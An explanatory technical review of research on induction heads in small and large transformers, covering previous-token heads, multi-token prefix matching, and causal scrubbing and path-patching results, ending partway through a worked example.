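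Many recent models have no positional embeddings to isolate. They use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key by angles proportional to the position. If a head's query and key are otherwise the same everywhere, its score depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between the two positions:

$$\ell(\Delta) = \sum_p A_p \cos(\theta_p \Delta - \varphi_p).$$

Here $\theta_p$ is the angle by which pair $p$ rotates per position, $A_p$ is the pair's strength, and $\varphi_p$ is a fixed offset between key and query. When $\varphi_p = \theta_p$, every term peaks at $\Delta = 1$, so the head attends to the previous token.

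Fittschen and colleagues found a previous-token head that works much like this, in which the fast-rotating pairs produce the peak. Its queries and keys are 97 to 98 percent constant across tokens, and come mostly from a vector that the first layer's MLP writes at every position. In a rough counterpart of Farrell's position-only run, they replaced the MLP's output with its average, which removes any information about individual tokens from it. The head's score was 0.99 before the change and 1.00 after it. Setting the output to zero instead reduced the score to 0.03.

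They also tested whether the induction heads in this model rely on previous-token heads. When they removed the model's two previous-token heads, the prefix-matching score of one induction head fell from 0.70 to 0.01. This is much stronger evidence for the two-step circuit than seeing both patterns in the same model.

### When induction heads appear in training

Olsson and colleagues used the prefix-matching score to follow 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same interval, in-context learning (measured as the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token of a text) rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. The training loss curve also had a visible bump. One-layer models did not go through this change.

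The change also showed up in individual predictions. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at finishing "The Dursleys", a name that recurs throughout the passage. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that copies after matching one token would make this error. So would a head that matches both the full stop and "Mrs", because "Mrs Potter" and one earlier "Mrs Dursley" both begin sentences.

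Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn to combine heads across layers in general at that point in training, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms at once. For their larger models, they had only about 15 snapshots of training, so changes that seem simultaneous might not be. The in-context learning score stayed at about 0.4 afterwards, but the mechanism behind in-context learning may have changed.

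They graded their evidence separately for two claims, that induction heads contribute to in-context learning at all and that they account for most of it:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

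The causal grades rest on ablations, which cover only small models of up to six layers. For the larger models, the evidence is similar training curves, examples of individual heads, and extrapolation from the small models. A grade of "medium" seems a little generous for the claim that induction heads contribute most of the in-context learning in large models, since none of this evidence measures how much of it they contribute.

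Chen and colleagues later changed the training data of Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters. Duplicating the texts that most influenced an induction head made the head form sooner, and in-context learning improved along with it. Leaving these texts out delayed both, while changing the same number of random texts had little effect. The influential texts were often highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. Repetitive text could also improve in-context learning in some other way, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden common cause remains possible. The result strengthens the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models, but it doesn't provide the missing causal evidence for large ones.

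### What attention patterns cannot show

The positions a head reads may already hold information from further back, and the number of layers limits how much further. If the heads in one layer read at most $w$ positions back, information can move $w$ positions in that layer. The next layer can move it another $w$. After $L$ layers, the output can depend on tokens up to

$$L \times w$$

positions back. *LT2* (2026) proves this by induction on the number of passes. (If the window of $w$ positions includes the current one, as it does there, the reach is $L(w-1)$.) In a 12-layer model whose heads all attended only to the current and the previous token, the prediction could still depend on the last 13 tokens. Attention patterns that never leave the last two tokens are therefore compatible with a window more than six times as long.

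This is only an upper limit. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, measured how much information actually travels this way. They gave five models a text with a secret code, followed by filler and a question about the code, and let the models keep the keys and values of only the latest 512 positions. The models chose among four answers, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

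When the code's own position was just beyond the range of attention, accuracy was 100 percent for Muse Glimmer, a Meta model with 30 billion parameters, and 97 percent for Mistral 7B. It was 82 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, and 47 and 32 percent for two smaller Qwen models. The more accurate models must have read the code from later positions that contained information about it.

The information didn't always last long. The researchers also tested a version with a longer introduction to the code, which added eight positions to the distance. Muse Glimmer and Mistral still answered correctly 96 and 89 percent of the time, but Llama fell to 56 percent and the Qwen models were near chance. A model's possible reach can therefore be much longer than its useful reach, and neither can be determined from the attention weights.

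Attention on BOS can also make a score misleading. A previous-token head that put 60 percent of its attention on BOS and 40 percent on the previous token would fail the 0.5 cut-off. But if the value vector at BOS is close to zero, the head still writes a clean, though weaker, copy of the previous token. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) still reports that performance collapses when models can no longer attend to the first few tokens, including BOS.

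Induction may take up little of a model's attention on ordinary text even when scores on random tokens are high. According to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), the classic induction pattern accounts for less than 2 percent of Mistral 7B's attention on prose. This measurement involved no ablations, so the pattern's effect on predictions could be larger or smaller than that share suggests.

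Different mechanisms can produce a perfect diagonal. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second kind of induction head in GPT-2. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. This produces the same attention pattern as the standard circuit, but doesn't require a previous-token head to copy information about each token to the next position.

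Researchers can test a description of an attention pattern by forcing the head to follow it. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research did this in two-layer attention-only models, in a replication published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper, and compared the results with the rise in loss from removing each head. Forcing the previous-token head to attend only to the previous token avoided 99 percent of the rise in loss caused by removing it, so the simple description of that head is almost complete.

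The induction head was harder to describe. Attention to the first token and to exact one-token matches recovered only about 65 percent of the head's effect. Adding two-token matches, of the form "A B C … A B", recovered another 10 percent, leaving about a quarter unexplained. The gain from the longer matches suggests that even in these small models, the head's attention depended on more than the current token.

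## How far back a two-layer model looks when prefixes are ambiguous

A small two-layer model can use up to the last four tokens to decide which earlier sequence to continue. It clearly prefers the right continuation when it has to match two or three tokens, but the preference is slight at four and absent at five. Farrell measured this in *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, using the ambiguous sequence "A X B … C X D … A X" and longer versions of it.

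The model has attention heads but no MLPs. According to *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, its residual stream has 512 dimensions, and it was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80 percent web text and 20 percent Python code. Farrell studies one induction head in its second layer. The first layer contains the previous-token head and the head that attends mainly two positions back, which Farrell calls the "look-back-two" head.

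### The test

Each input consists of three stretches. At length 4, for example, it reads:

A X Y B C X Y D A X Y

The third stretch repeats the first and stops just before B, so its A is the only evidence that B should come next rather than D.

The length counts every token in a full stretch, including the first token and the successor. At length 2 there are no shared tokens, so matching the current token is enough. Each further token in the stretch adds one to the number that the model has to match. Farrell averaged the results over 1,000 random sequences at each length:

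| Length of stretch | Tokens to match | Probability of B (right) | Probability of D (wrong) | Mean logit difference, B minus D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 6.13 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.047 | 0.049 | −0.14 |

The post's example for length 5 has four shared tokens, which would make it length 6 by Farrell's definition. The second column follows the definition. If the example were right instead, the model would look one token further back.

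A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. A difference of 2.65 means B is about 14 times as likely as D, 1.37 means about 4 times, and 0.32 means about 1.4 times. The average probabilities in the table give smaller ratios (about 5 at length 3) because sequences in which D gets an unusually high probability count for more in those averages.

Farrell counts length 5 as a success because B is ahead on average, but the model may not prefer B in every sequence. The post doesn't report how much the logit difference varies between sequences. If its standard deviation were 3, the average of 1,000 sequences would have a standard error of about 0.1. The result at length 5 would then be fairly secure, but the −0.14 at length 6 would be hard to tell from zero.

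Farrell suggests that matching several tokens helps the model finish words that the tokeniser splits into three or more pieces, or continue repetitive text such as code. Either would explain why such a small model uses some of its limited capacity to match several tokens.

### Why the right token gets only about 6 percent

The probabilities are low even without ambiguity. At length 2 there is no competing stretch, yet B's probability is only 0.064. At every length, B and D together get less than 10 percent of the probability.

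The softmax divides the probability among the whole vocabulary, so B can have a much higher logit than any other token and still get a small share. Suppose there are 50,000 tokens and all except B have the same logit. B's logit must be about 8.1 higher than the others for its probability to reach 0.064, which is 3,200 times chance. For a probability of 0.89, it must be about 12.9 higher.

The same model does reach a probability of 0.89 on ordinary text. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, another post on the same blog, reports that after the prompt "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", the model gave that probability to "urs", the next piece of the name. On random tokens, the rest of the model has no familiar text to work with, and whatever it has learned about what usually follows X can only lower B's probability.

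The logit difference is therefore the better measure for judging the length of the search key, because it compares only the two candidates and doesn't change if the model gives more or less probability to other tokens.

### The look-back-two head

The textbook circuit would leave B and D tied at every length above 2. Farrell proposes that the look-back-two head breaks the tie.

This head finds its targets mostly by position. When Farrell ran the model on positional embeddings alone in *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, the head put about 0.59 of its attention two positions back, 0.28 on the previous token and 0.10 three positions back. Adding the token embeddings spreads a little attention to the current token and the tokens four and five positions back. The head therefore writes a weighted mix of roughly the last four or five tokens into the residual stream at every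 position.

The induction head's query at the final position would represent the current token, the token before it and this mix of recent tokens. Its keys at B and D would represent the preceding token and the mix at each position. B's mix contains A, as the final position's does, whereas D's contains C, so B should get the higher attention score.

This also suggests why the preference fades. The mix has to include A at both the final token and B. At length 3, A is one position before the final token and two before B. At length 6, those distances are four and five, which are at the edge of the head's range.

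Multiplying the position-only weights at the two distances gives a rough estimate. The product is about 0.17 at length 3 (0.28 × 0.59), about 0.06 at length 4 (0.59 × 0.10), and close to zero at length 5. The real decline is more gradual, as one would expect given that attention is spread more widely in the complete model and the previous-token head also helps at length 3.

The longer match seems to break ties, but copying doesn't seem to require it. In the Dursley prompt, "D" follows "Mrs" the first time and "Mr" the second, so the last two tokens had not occurred together before, but the model still copied "urs". *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* breaks down the induction head's queries and keys for this prompt using sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a vector as a sum of learned components. Most of the components had the form "I am X" in the queries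 and "I follow X" in the keys.

With the rebuilt keys and queries, the probability of "urs" was 0.88. Removing the single key component for "I follow D" cut it to 0.008, and keeping only that component left it at 0.78. A one-token match was nearly enough here, but "D" had occurred only once before, so the model had no competing matches to choose between. The autoencoder also reproduced the keys imperfectly, recovering 88 percent of the loss the model would suffer without them. Weak information about earlier tokens could be part of what it missed.

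### Which heads supply the query

Farrell tested part of the proposal with activation patching, which copies a component's internal values from one run of the model into another. The clean input was the ambiguous sequence. In the corrupted input, the final stretch began with C instead of A, which made D the right answer. Farrell patched one head at a time and measured how far this moved the model's preference from the corrupted result (0) towards the clean one (1).

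The induction head mattered a great deal at every length from 2 to 5. The important heads in the first layer changed with the length:

- At length 3, both the previous-token head and the look-back-two head mattered.
- At lengths 4 and 5, the look-back-two head mattered most and the previous-token head became less important.

Farrell had predicted this shift. At length 3, the token that differs between the two inputs is directly before the final token, so the previous-token head can attend to it. At lengths 4 and 5, that head attends only to a shared token, and the model has to get A from the broader mix.

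However, this test covers only the query half of the mechanism. The two inputs are identical until the final stretch begins, so the keys at B and D are the same in both runs, and patching can show only which heads bring information about A or C to the query. It is reasonable to infer from the look-back-two head's attention pattern that it also writes A into B's key. One could test this by exchanging the first tokens of the two earlier stretches and patching the head at the positions of B and D.

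### Does the model keep track of word order?

Adding up the vectors of several tokens can lose their order. Farrell points out that the mix may be unordered unless the head also copies information about position, and that the model might then make mistakes when familiar tokens return in a new order. To check, Farrell used this sequence:

A Y X B C X Y D A Y X B C X Y D Y A X

X occurs four times before its final appearance, followed twice by B and twice by Y. A comes directly before the final X but not before any earlier one. A head that matched the last two tokens in order would find no match. A head that ignored their order would favour B, because both A and Y came shortly before X in the stretches that end in B.

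The model strongly preferred B to Y, with a logit difference of 5.61. Farrell thinks this suggests that the look-back-two head is not very sensitive to word order, but says the test isn't conclusive about how the head behaves.

That caution is warranted because the difference is about twice the 2.65 for correctly ordered stretches of length 3, so something other than tolerance for a changed order probably contributes. The stretches that end in B share two distinguishing tokens with the ending, and the model sees each of them twice. The two candidates also differ in that Y occurs in several places in the sequence, while B occurs only after X. Comparing this ending with the correctly ordered "A Y X" would show how much the change of order reduces the difference.

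The mix depends at least partly on token order. With the position-only weights, a token two positions back counts about twice as much as the previous token, so "A Y" and "Y A" produce different mixes. The previous-token head also records which token came last. The model probably has some information about order but relies on it only weakly.

### The pull towards later successors

The induction head slightly prefers later successors, which puts B at a disadvantage in the main test. In *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, Farrell gave the same model inputs that contained A followed by B, then A followed by C, and ended with a third A. Farrell kept the first pair in place and moved the second closer to the end, with 2,000 random samples at each position.

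When the second A was more than four positions from the end, B and C were about equally likely. When the second A was closer, the probability of C rose considerably and that of B stayed about the same. The induction head's attention followed the same pattern. On random sequences without planned repetition, the head also attended more to later tokens, and this trend continued over 48 tokens.

In the main test, the stretches follow each other without filler, at least in the printed sequences. For lengths up to 4, the second copy of the current token is therefore within four positions of the end, where the pull was strongest, but the model still prefers B. When Farrell reversed the two earlier stretches at length 3, so that B came later, the result was similar, with a slightly higher probability of B.

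The recency bias matters more for the result at length 6. A difference of −0.14 could mean that the model ignores A and slightly favours the later token, or that A still helps a little, but less than the recency bias hurts. Running the same test with the final A replaced by C would distinguish the two explanations, because the recency bias would be roughly the same in both versions and comparing them would cancel it out. Farrell's patching used such pairs, but only up to length 5.

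The cause of this trend is less clear. The trend remained when Farrell removed the positional embeddings, and also when only one first-layer head was active, for almost any choice of head. Farrell tentatively suggests that many first-layer heads average over all the tokens so far. The average of n unrelated vectors of equal length shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it is about 0.71 times their length at position 2 and 0.14 times at position 50. Position would then affect the size of these averages even if no head had learned to represent position. This would explain why the vectors shrink, but Farrell doesn't trace how smaller vectors lead to more attention.

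It also doesn't obviously explain why the pull grew so quickly within the last four positions. The look-back-two head could be responsible. The mixes at nearby positions share some recent tokens, so a head that compares mixes would favour nearby candidates even with no preference for recent tokens as such.

Not all other models share this preference. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times to Qwen2.5-1.5B. One induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested larger models on random sequences in which one token recurred with a different successor each time. Mistral favoured the later successors, while Gemma favoured those in the middle when there were few repetitions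 and those near the end when there were many.

Some of the preference for recent tokens may not come from induction heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* reports that Llama, Mistral and Gemma assign slightly higher probabilities to tokens near the end of a random list. Removing either induction heads or other heads tended to strengthen the effect.

### The same test in larger models

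Farrell's results come from an informal blog post about one small model, and tests on random tokens may not show everything the model does with real text. The result for length 3, at least, also holds in larger models. Bajaj and colleagues gave each input five three-token stretches instead of two, all with the same middle token, and put 200 random tokens between them. The input ended with the first two tokens of one stretch.

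All four transformers, with seven to nine billion parameters each, gave the right successor the highest probability at most positions in the stretch. The wrong successors often had smaller peaks, as one would expect if a model pays some attention to a candidate when only the current token matches. The probabilities were also low here, from around 0.001 in Llama to around 0.1 in Mistral. Because each stretch has only one shared token, matching the last two tokens is enough for this task, so the experiment doesn't show whether these models can use the third or fourth token from the end.

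## Which tokens the induction head depends on

A model must match several tokens to continue Farrell's ambiguous sequences correctly. In ordinary text, one token is often enough to find the right continuation, so a model that can make longer matches may rarely need them. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, measured what the induction heads of another two-layer model use on web text. The textbook circuit accounted for only about a third of the heads' contribution. Letting the heads use the last three tokens increased that share, but the largest single increase came from describing the one-token match more accurately.

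### Replacing everything that should not matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method for testing explanations of how a model works. Researchers first state which inputs matter to each part of the model. They then run the model with the other inputs taken from an unrelated text, and measure how well it still predicts. If the explanation is right, the swaps should not make the predictions worse, because they replace only information that the model doesn't use.

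In the textbook circuit, the induction head's query contains only the current token. To test this on a passage that mentions the Dursleys twice, a researcher can compute the query from the second "urs" in the passage and the first layer's output on an unrelated article. The head should still attend to the earlier "ley". If it doesn't, the query normally contains something more than the current token.

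Setting the supposedly unimportant values to zero or to their average would be a simpler test, but it can put the model in a state that never occurs on real text, and it removes variation that the model may depend on. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a model with a backup module that takes over whenever the main module outputs zero. Setting the main module's output to zero therefore makes that module look useless, while replacing its output with its output on another input shows that the model relies on it.

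The choice of replacement also affects results in real models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well removing one head at a time identifies backup heads in GPT-2 small. Replacing a head's output with zeros scored 0.60 and replacing it with averages scored 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What "loss recovered" means

Redwood's model has two layers with eight attention heads each, and no MLPs. From the attention patterns, the researchers picked out two induction heads in the second layer, 1.5 and 1.6 (layers and heads are numbered from zero). Head 0.0, in the first layer, attends mainly to the previous token.

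With the model intact, the average loss on the test examples was 0.160. When the researchers fed another text to the two induction heads and left the rest of the model alone, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is the part of the model's performance that the hypotheses have to explain. If a hypothesis leaves the model with a loss of $L$ after the swaps, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160} \times 100\%.$$

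A loss of 0.180, for instance, would mean that the hypothesis recovers about 62 percent.

This percentage is not a fraction of the mechanism, because it can fall below zero or exceed 100 percent. It falls below zero if the swaps do more damage than cutting the induction heads off from the text altogether, and it can exceed 100 percent if the swaps remove something that was hurting the predictions. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a similar measure that rose above 100 percent, and explains that the swaps had removed distracting pathways outside the circuit.

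The percentage also depends heavily on the baseline. In the same project, Redwood tested a hypothesis about a model that checks whether parentheses balance, and used randomly shuffled answers as the baseline. The hypothesis recovered 72 percent of the loss, but the loss after the swaps was 1.22, higher than the 0.57 a model would get by ignoring its input and always giving the same probability.

Averaging can also hide a false hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2, so its average error is 2. Suppose the hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number. Replacing that number with the last number from another list leaves the error at 2 half the time, reduces it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average is still 2, so the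 false hypothesis recovers 100 percent.

A developer of causal scrubbing later commented on the original post that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret these percentages. They would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95 percent, but they were unsure what to make of much lower scores. The percentages are most useful for comparing hypotheses about the same model, tested on the same data with the same baseline.

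### From the textbook circuit to three tokens

The researchers began with the textbook circuit. The values and queries depended only on the token at their own position, and the keys only on what head 0.0 copied from one position back. They tested the three parts separately and then together, and refined the hypothesis step by step:

| What the induction heads may use | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
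|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Plus the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus a better account of heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Plus the previous-token head's exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

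The low score for the complete textbook circuit did not surprise the researchers. They had asked some of the people who did the original work on induction heads to guess the score, and the guesses were roughly right.

The combined score is close to the product of the three separate scores. For the textbook circuit, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 0.36, and the other rows fit about as well. Moderate errors in the three parts therefore compound into a large one, so a circuit can have a combined score of 35 percent even if each part scores at least 50 percent.

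The first refinement concerns heads that often attend to their own position. Such a head transforms the current token in a predictable way and adds the result to the residual stream, where the induction heads can read it alongside the original. The researchers now let the induction heads use this transformed version, and let the keys use what any first-layer head copies from one position back. They still took the first layer's attention patterns from the other text, so only the usual behaviour of these heads could help. This raised the combined score from 35 to 62 percent without adding any tokens to the search key.

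The second refinement let queries and keys depend on the token at their own position and the two before it, which raised the combined score to 76 percent. The researchers tried other sets of positions and found that using these three tokens for both queries and keys was the smallest choice that captured nearly all of this gain.

The next problem was that some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", one head attended to all the other occurrences of "Democratic" in the text. In the first layer, this has the same effect as attending to the current token, because every copy has the same embedding and this model's values contain no position information. But the earlier tests used attention patterns from other texts, where the copies are in different places. A head that always puts all its attention on copies of the current token might then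 appear to put only 30 percent there.

The fix was to treat these heads as if they attended only to the current token, and to take any deviation from that behavior from the other text. This raised the score for the query from 87 to 97 percent and the combined score from 76 to 86 percent. Again, the change did not lengthen the search key.

The last refinement allows for irregularities in head 0.0. In "I've", the tokeniser splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, and at "ve" the head skips these and attends to "I". After "a" or "an", its attention tends to go two positions back. The researchers used a few such rules to sort positions into typical and atypical, and swapped the head's attention patterns only between positions of the same type. This brought the combined score to 89 percent.

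The researchers also reached 91 percent by leaving head 0.0 and the heads that attend to copies intact. That hypothesis is less informative because these heads could then pass on information from anywhere in the text, so they preferred a more specific explanation with a slightly lower score.

In the first three versions of the hypothesis, the values were easier to explain than the queries or the keys. A 2026 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes Anthropic's interpretability research, describes a similar division in a larger model. One induction head in that model makes approximate matches in poetry. All of the approximation is in the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and the head then copies literally.

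### What the three-token result means

The three-token limit applies to the information the heads use to find a match, not to how far away the match can be. The test texts were up to 300 tokens long, and B could be anywhere between the start and the current token. The result therefore doesn't support the window claim.

If each window contains three tokens, the head can match at most two of them in order. Suppose the text contains "W X A B … W X A". The window at the final position contains W, X and A, and the window at B's position contains X, A and B. Only X and A appear in both.

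Longer matches may not account for the whole improvement from 62 to 76 percent. B's own token is now part of the key, and the researchers suggested that the heads may copy some tokens more readily than others. The extra tokens could also affect whether the model copies at all. The test includes passages in which copying would be a mistake, and a head that used nearby tokens to detect these passages would recover more loss without matching a longer prefix. Scherlis's replication is better evidence that longer matches help, because it added only two-token matches to an idealised attention pattern.

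On the other hand, the choice of test examples probably understates the value of longer matches. The researchers kept only examples whose current token was on a list of tokens after which copying tends to help. To make the list, they compared a bigram table with a simple copying rule. If A has occurred earlier in the text, followed by B $m$ times and by something else $n$ times, the rule gives B the probability

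$$\sigma\big(\log P(B \mid A) - \log P(\text{not } B \mid A) + \beta m - \beta n\big),$$

where $P$ comes from the bigram table, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the strength of the copying. A token A was included if this rule had a lower average loss than the bigram table by more than a small threshold.

This rule matches one token, so the list favours tokens after which a one-token match works well. Almost anything can follow a token such as "the", so such tokens are likely to fail the test. They are also the tokens for which a longer match would help most in choosing between candidates. When the researchers included all tokens, their hypotheses recovered less of the loss.

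An average over natural text can also miss abilities that the model seldom uses. If two earlier stretches rarely share their last three tokens, matching a fourth will hardly change the average loss. The small effects Farrell found with three and four matching tokens are therefore compatible with a three-token window capturing nearly all of the gain here.

### Following individual paths

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) also studied this question, using a related method. Several later parts of a transformer can use the output of one head. Path patching gives each part its own copy of that output, so researchers can replace one copy with the head's output on another text without changing what the other parts receive. A hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter, and researchers give the other text to every path not on the list.

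The main example comes from a Carly Rae Jepsen song in which the line "I missed you so bad" repeats. The model predicts "much" after the first "so", but correctly predicts "bad" after the second. (GPT-NeoX-20B, a much larger model, had memorised the lyric and could predict "bad" the first time, without induction.) In the textbook account, the query at the second "so" matches the "preceded by so" label at "bad". A longer match would also use the "you" before each "so".

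Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead took the absolute difference in loss for each token before averaging, so that improvements on some tokens couldn't cancel out damage on others. They also used all tokens, not just those on the list. Both choices make high scores harder to reach. The textbook circuit explained 28.2 percent of the effect of the induction heads. Its query alone explained 48.7 percent, its key alone 53.3 percent and its value alone 64.1 percent.

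The refinements followed the same course as in the first study:

| Hypothesis | Causal scrubbing, listed tokens | Path patching, all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 35% | 28% |
| Same tokens, also read through other first-layer heads | 62% | 49% |
| Three-token windows | 76% | 55% |

The results for the keys suggested longer matches. Reading the same tokens through the other first-layer heads improved the query from 48.7 to 72.6 percent, but the key only to 55.8 percent. This test excluded any tokens before the A in "A B", and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that these earlier tokens were useful. Head 0.6 was a likely source of this information, because it attends to several recent tokens. When they then let both queries and keys use a longer stretch of tokens, three tokens was the shortest that performed well.

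Their key window starts three positions before B, one earlier than in the causal scrubbing study. In "W X A B … W X A", the window includes W, so this hypothesis does allow a match of three tokens in order. Both studies therefore arrive at the number three, but it implies a different match length in each.

They also found that head 1.5 seems to have a second function that involves no matching, which they call "parroting". The head copies words likely to recur in the same text, such as the proper nouns "Brazil" and "UFC", whatever the current token is. Allowing for this raised the explained share from 55.2 to 73.5 percent, whereas the longer window had added only 6.6 percentage points. So on ordinary text, much of what this head contributes doesn't depend on any search key, and a hypothesis about match length can't explain all of it.

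Copying can go wrong, as in an article about the musician Jon Batiste that mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the intact model predicts "Folk". When some of the induction head's paths are cut off from the text, the model copies less and gives "Jazz" a higher probability. The absolute measure counts this improvement as an error in the hypothesis because the altered model behaves differently from the original.

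The studies agree more closely when compared on the same kind of tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also report their errors on the listed tokens alone. There, the average unexplained difference was 0.219 with three-token windows, compared with 0.907 when the induction heads received a different text. The windows therefore explain 76 percent of the difference, the same percentage as in the causal scrubbing study. The match is partly luck, because the studies used different measures and key windows. The same calculation on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' figures for all tokens gives about 44 percent, but they report 55 percent elsewhere, so the 76 percent may not be exact.

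### One model or two?

The two studies almost certainly used the same model. Both describe a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer, trained on the same collection of web pages and with the same unusual way of handling position. Both identify 0.0 as the previous-token head and 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads. Head numbers are arbitrary, so two separately trained models would be unlikely to have these roles in the same three heads. The studies also share an author and an institution, though neither states that the model is the same.

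The losses reported for the causal scrubbing study are inconsistent with the average absolute difference of 0.907 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give for the listed tokens. Losses are never negative, so the average absolute difference between two sets of losses can't exceed the sum of their averages, which here is 0.160 + 0.213 = 0.373. The most likely explanation is that Redwood divided the total loss on the listed tokens by the number of all tokens, which would shrink both losses by the same factor and leave the percentages unchanged.

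The model is public. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) used a Redwood model from an open software library, and that model fits the description. The paper took its method for collecting examples of induction from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It tests ways of finding circuits automatically and doesn't vary the number of tokens in the search key.

The agreement between the first two studies is therefore more a check on the methods than a replication in a second model. The result holds under a stricter measure and for a broader set of tokens. The independent evidence for matches of more than one token comes from other models, including the one Farrell studied, which was trained on different data.

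Masked diffusion language models show a similar result. They fill in gaps using the text on both sides, so their induction heads can match tokens before and after the gap. In small models of this type, *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found an effective window of five tokens (the gap and two tokens on each side). Matching the tokens two positions away as well as those next to the gap nearly doubled the models' induction score, because the extra context sharpened the heads' attention to the correct source.

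Path patching also works on much larger models, though so far it has given less detail there. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) applied it to the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, after rounding the model's internal values so coarsely that induction suffered. The researchers then restored the exact output of one head at a time, each time for only one of the later parts of the model that read it. Restoring a head near the start of the model improved induction through the queries and keys of heads in layers 22 to 24. They restored the queries and keys together, so the result doesn't show whether the head acts only through the keys, as in the textbook account, or supports a longer match that also needs earlier tokens in the query.

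## How one head can match several tokens at once

Redwood Research's experiments suggest that the induction heads in a small model use about three recent tokens, but they don't explain how a head would combine them. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, by D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, describes a circuit that could do this. One head compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position, and each matching token increases the attention on that position. The head can match up to k tokens, and positions that match on fewer than k still get some attention.

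### The circuit

The circuit has k heads in the first layer and one in the second:

1. Each first-layer head copies a token from a fixed distance. The first head copies the previous token, the second copies the token two positions back, and so on up to k. Every position then holds its own token and the k tokens before it.
2. At the final position, the second-layer head forms a query from the last k tokens, which are the current token and the first k − 1 copies.
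3. At each candidate position, the key consists of all k copies and leaves out the position's own token. The head therefore compares the end of the input with what came *before* the candidate.
4. The head adds up the matches, attends to each candidate in proportion to the exponential of the total, and copies the candidate's own token.

With k = 1, this is the standard induction-head circuit. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves that two layers and k heads are also enough for a head that counts only exact matches. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that one head per layer is enough.

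Let $x_1, \dots, x_T$ be the input, with $x_T$ the current token. Written out candidate by candidate, the circuit gives token $m$ the probability

$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{j=k+1}^{T} e^{s_j}\,[x_j = m]}{\sum_{j=k+1}^{T} e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_j = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\,[x_{j-r} = x_{T-r+1}].$$

Here $j$ is the position of a token the head might copy, and $s_j$ is its attention score. The number $r$ counts backwards through the prefix, so $r = 1$ is the current token and $r = 2$ is the one before it. The match weight $\beta_r$ is how much agreement on that token adds to the score. Square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise. The sums start at $k + 1$ because earlier positions don't have $k$ tokens before them.

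In this idealised model, the probability of a token is the total attention on the candidates where it occurs, with no final softmax over the vocabulary.

### A worked example

Take k = 2 and the input "A X B C X D A X". The last two tokens are A X, and the candidates run from the third token to the eighth. If each matching token adds 2 to the score, the head distributes its attention like this:

| Candidate | Two tokens before it | Matching tokens | Weight | Share of attention |
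|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (3rd) | A X | 2 | $e^4 \approx 54.6$ | 0.827 |
| C (4th) | X B | 0 | 1 | 0.015 |
| X (5th) | B C | 0 | 1 | 0.015 |
| D (6th) | C X | 1 | $e^2 \approx 7.4$ | 0.112 |
| A (7th) | X D | 0 | 1 | 0.015 |
| X (8th) | D A | 0 | 1 | 0.015 |

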